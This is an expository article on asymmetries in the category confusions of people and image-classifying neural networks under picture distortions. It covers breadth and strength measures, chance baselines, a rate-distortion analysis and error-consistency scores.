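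Observers A and B are both right 70% of the time. A mixes up every pair of categories, each slightly more often in one direction than the other. B never confuses cats with dogs but calls nearly half of each "bottle", and makes no other errors. Symmetric methods average the two directions, which gives B a cat–bottle confusion rate of 22.5%. An observer who mixed up cats and bottles equally often in both directions could have the same rate.

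Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, describe such patterns with three numbers. Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of pictures of category $i$ that an observer calls $j$. Breadth is the share of category pairs for which $C_{ij}$ and $C_{ji}$ differ, and strength is the average difference among those pairs. The third number is an overall index,

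$$A = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{i\neq j}(C_{ij}-C_{ji})^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2}},$$

which runs from 0 for a symmetric matrix to 1.41 if no pair has errors in both directions. Observer A has a breadth of 1, a strength of 0.02 and an index of 0.13. Observer B has a breadth of 0.67, a strength of 0.45 and an index of 1.41.

### People and networks under distortion

Caglar and colleagues took their data from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018). In about 83,000 trials, people saw a photograph for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. The experiments used twelve kinds of distortion, including blur, noise, low contrast and rotation, most at several levels. The networks were three CNNs with ordinary ImageNet training (GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) and many ResNet-50s trained from scratch on distorted pictures.

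People showed some asymmetry in more category pairs than the networks did (71% versus 54%), but the networks' asymmetries were larger on average (0.141 versus 0.042). The networks' errors were also more concentrated, with the three categories that received the most errors accounting for 63% of a network's mistakes and 41% of people's.

The category that ResNet-152 overused varied with the distortion. Under strong noise, it answered "bottle" to almost everything, and when the picture's phases were scrambled, it favoured "dog" or "bird". People kept using all 16 answers about equally often.

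Retraining on distorted pictures helped only some of the networks. The largest group of retrained ResNet-50s remained more asymmetric than people, with an asymmetry index of 1.21 compared with 1.04 for people. Two smaller groups matched people on the index, but with a different combination of breadth and strength of asymmetry.

| Observer | Breadth | Strength | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.71 | 0.042 | 56% |
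| Three ordinary CNNs | 0.45 to 0.46 | 0.12 to 0.15 | 50% to 52% |
| ResNet-50s specialised in one distortion | 0.50 | 0.030 | 79% |
| ResNet-50s trained on mixtures of noise | 0.58 | 0.025 | 78% |

Caglar and colleagues conclude that this training weakens the asymmetries without restoring the spread seen in people. However, the two retrained groups make only about half as many errors as people, so they have fewer errors to spread.

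### How much of the breadth is noise

Breadth counts a pair as asymmetric if its two rates differ by more than $10^{-12}$, so one extra mistake in one direction is enough. Even when the underlying rates are equal, the counts will often differ by chance.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate for an observer with no directional preference, who makes each of the 15 possible mistakes for a category 3% of the time. This observer is right 55% of the time, about as often as the people in the experiment. At most distortion levels, each person saw 10 pictures per category, so pooling five or six people gives 50 to 60.

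| Observer | Trials per category | Breadth | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| No directional preference | 10 | 0.40 | 0.114 |
| No directional preference | 50 | 0.76 | 0.034 |
| People, pooled | mostly 50 to 60 | 0.71 | 0.042 |

Chance alone can therefore produce nearly all of the "broad but weak" human profile. The match is only rough, because real errors are less evenly spread and some distortion levels are much harder than others. But the 71% figure mainly reflects how widely people's mistakes are scattered, and is not evidence that they have a consistent directional preference in most pairs.

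To check the effect of pooling, Caglar and colleagues reduced the pooled human data to one person's number of trials. The median breadth fell to 0.33, close to the 0.32 for individuals. They therefore treat breadth as a property of the group and rely on low strength to describe individuals.

The reported individual strengths, 0.024 to 0.043, are puzzlingly low. With 10 pictures per category, two unequal rates nearly always differ by at least 0.1, so an average over unequal pairs at a single distortion level should be higher. The figures may include pairs with equal rates or combine several distortion levels.

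By the same calculation, an observer without directional preferences who is right 79% of the time would have a breadth of about 0.62 with 50 trials per category. The retrained networks' 0.50 and 0.58 are not far below that, so much of their narrowness probably comes from their accuracy. The ordinary CNNs' asymmetries, however, are several times as large as noise would produce, and their absorbing categories are easy to see in the raw answers.

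### The rate-distortion analysis

Caglar and colleagues also asked whether the direction of errors is related to how well a system copes with limited information. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, describes the trade-off between the information a channel carries (the rate) and the average cost of its errors (the distortion). With 16 equally common categories, perfect answers carry 4 bits of information about the picture's category and random ones carry none. The analysis has four steps:

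1. Treat the observer as a noisy channel, with the true category as the input and the answer as the output.
2. Find a table of costs $\rho(x,y)$, one for each way of calling $x$ by the name $y$, under which the observed errors would be an efficient use of limited information. The fit favours symmetric costs unless the data point the other way.
3. Vary a number $\lambda$ that sets how much the costs matter, and compute the best possible channel for each value, $q(y\mid x) \propto p(y)\,e^{-\lambda\rho(x,y)}$, where $p(y)$ is how often the channel gives answer $y$.
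4. Plot the rate against the distortion for all these channels, and summarise the curve by its typical slope, by how much the slope varies (curvature) and by the area beneath it.

A larger area means the system keeps more information at each level of tolerated error. High curvature means performance drops suddenly rather than gradually.

At first, asymmetry seemed closely related to these summaries. Among the largest group of retrained networks, the rank correlation between the asymmetry index and the area was −0.73, and for the three ordinary CNNs it was about −0.4. But accuracy affects both quantities. Once the researchers compared systems on the same distortion level and controlled for accuracy, most of the links disappeared:

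- For the area, only the largest retrained group kept a reliable link, and its direction reversed, so that more asymmetry went with a larger area.
- For the slope, only the networks specialised in one distortion kept a link, and it vanished when the researchers used a narrower range of $\lambda$.
- For curvature, no group kept a link.

The human data showed no reliable link after this control either, though 81 human matrices may be too few to detect one.

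The remaining argument rests on simulations in which Caglar and colleagues built two kinds of artificial system. In the first, costs were slightly asymmetric across many pairs of categories, and in the second, they were heavily skewed towards a few categories. At equal accuracy, stronger asymmetry increased the area for the first kind and reduced it for the second, in all 15 combinations of settings. The simulations show that the arrangement of errors can matter independently of accuracy, but not that it explains the difference between people and networks. The fitting method also failed to recover the directional part of the costs for systems with absorbing categories, which are the ones that resemble ordinary CNNs.

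### Agreement on individual pictures

A confusion matrix adds up answers over many pictures, so two observers can have identical matrices while failing on different photographs. Error consistency compares them picture by picture. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, start from the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong, $c_{\text{obs}}$. Two independent observers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ would agree in this sense on a share

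$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2),$$

and error consistency is the agreement beyond that, as a fraction of the most there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Two observers who are each right 80% of the time should agree, by both being right or both being wrong, on 68% of pictures by chance. If they agree on 84%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when the accuracies are equal, $\kappa$ is the probability with which one observer would have to copy the other to produce the observed agreement, if they answered independently the rest of the time.

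In the 2020 study, which used pictures with conflicting shape and texture, agreement ($\kappa$) was 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and a ResNet-50. Agreement between people and AlexNet was 0.080. The brain-inspired CORnet-S had an agreement of 0.066 with people and 0.711 with the ResNet-50. On line drawings, the highest agreement of all was 0.793, between a 121-layer CNN and an 18-layer CNN.

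Newer models have narrowed the gap with people. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures. The best models matched or exceeded people's accuracy on most sets, and training on more images often raised their error consistency with people. People still agreed with one another more than with any model.

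Klein and colleagues reanalysed these data by repeatedly drawing random samples of the trials. The gap between people and models remained, and a CLIP vision transformer was closest to people. Most of the ranking below it is uncertain because the margins of error of neighbouring models overlap. Even with 400 trials, the margin for a single pair of observers can span 0.2, so Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000.

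Unequal accuracies also limit the score. If one observer is right 95% of the time and another 60%, they can agree on at most 65% of pictures, and $\kappa$ cannot exceed 0.15. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes part of the low agreement between people and networks to differences in accuracy, and the very high agreement between networks partly to biases in their decisions. Absorbing categories would raise agreement between networks in this way. Two networks that answered "bottle" to everything would be right and wrong on exactly the same pictures, so their $\kappa$ would be 1 whatever features they had learned.

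Error consistency ignores which wrong answer an observer gives, so it can miss differences in the direction of confusions. When Caglar and colleagues pooled the trials across distortion levels, six of the models that rank as most human-like on error consistency had an average breadth of 0.50, compared with 0.92 for people.

### Do the asymmetries come from locality?

Those six models are among the 15 modern networks that Caglar and colleagues tested, which include three vision transformers, two small-patch BagNets, and several kinds of CNN. The table shows some of these groups, again with trials pooled across distortion levels.

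| Observer | Breadth | Strength | Index | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.92 | 0.022 | 0.88 | 62% |
| BagNets | 0.72 | 0.090 | 1.28 | 39% |
| Large CNNs trained on more images | 0.58 | 0.050 | 1.24 | 67% |
| Vision transformers | 0.47 | 0.059 | 1.33 | 71% |

Trial numbers distort this comparison too, because the human matrices contain about 308 trials per category and each network's only about 77. An observer with no directional preference and evenly spread errors would score about 0.47 on the index with the human accuracy and number of trials, and 0.89 with the transformers'. That difference is about as large as the measured gap between people and transformers. For breadth, the same calculation gives 0.90 for people and 0.75 for transformers. The transformers' measured breadth is 0.47, which is too low for trial numbers to explain, so their mistakes do fall on fewer pairs.

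The BagNets spread their errors more widely than the transformers do, which is the opposite of what we would expect if locality concentrated errors. This is partly because the BagNets are less accurate and so make more errors. Transformers and large CNNs have similar accuracies, so comparing them is fairer, and the transformers are no more like people than the large CNNs are on any of the three measures.

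The same holds across the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes. Caglar and colleagues estimated the effective number of wrong labels that each class's errors are spread across. At the lowest contrast they tested, it was 12.7 for a ResNet-50 and 4.3 for a ViT-B/16, compared with about 46 for a simulated system with widely spread errors.

The way a network turns its activations into an answer may contribute more. People who cannot recognise a picture guess, as participants in the 2018 experiment were told to do, whereas a network always gives its most probable category, even if its lead is slight. Choosing the networks' answers at random according to their probabilities spread the answers more evenly but greatly lowered accuracy.

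The 2018 study also added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet labels within each of the 16 categories, so a network that considered every label equally likely would answer "dog", because dogs make up so many of ImageNet's labels. Geirhos and colleagues found that the frequency of the categories did not fully account for the biases, and it cannot explain why a network labels a noisy picture a bottle.

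Training has a clearer effect than architecture in these data. The ResNet-50s trained on distorted pictures have essentially the same convolutional layers, and the same built-in locality, whichever distortions were used. Yet some have strong absorbing categories while others spread their errors about as evenly as people do, so locality cannot account for the differences among them. In the specialised networks, the most-confused category took 15% of the errors by Caglar and colleagues' measure of concentration, compared with 18% for people and 38% for the largest retrained group.
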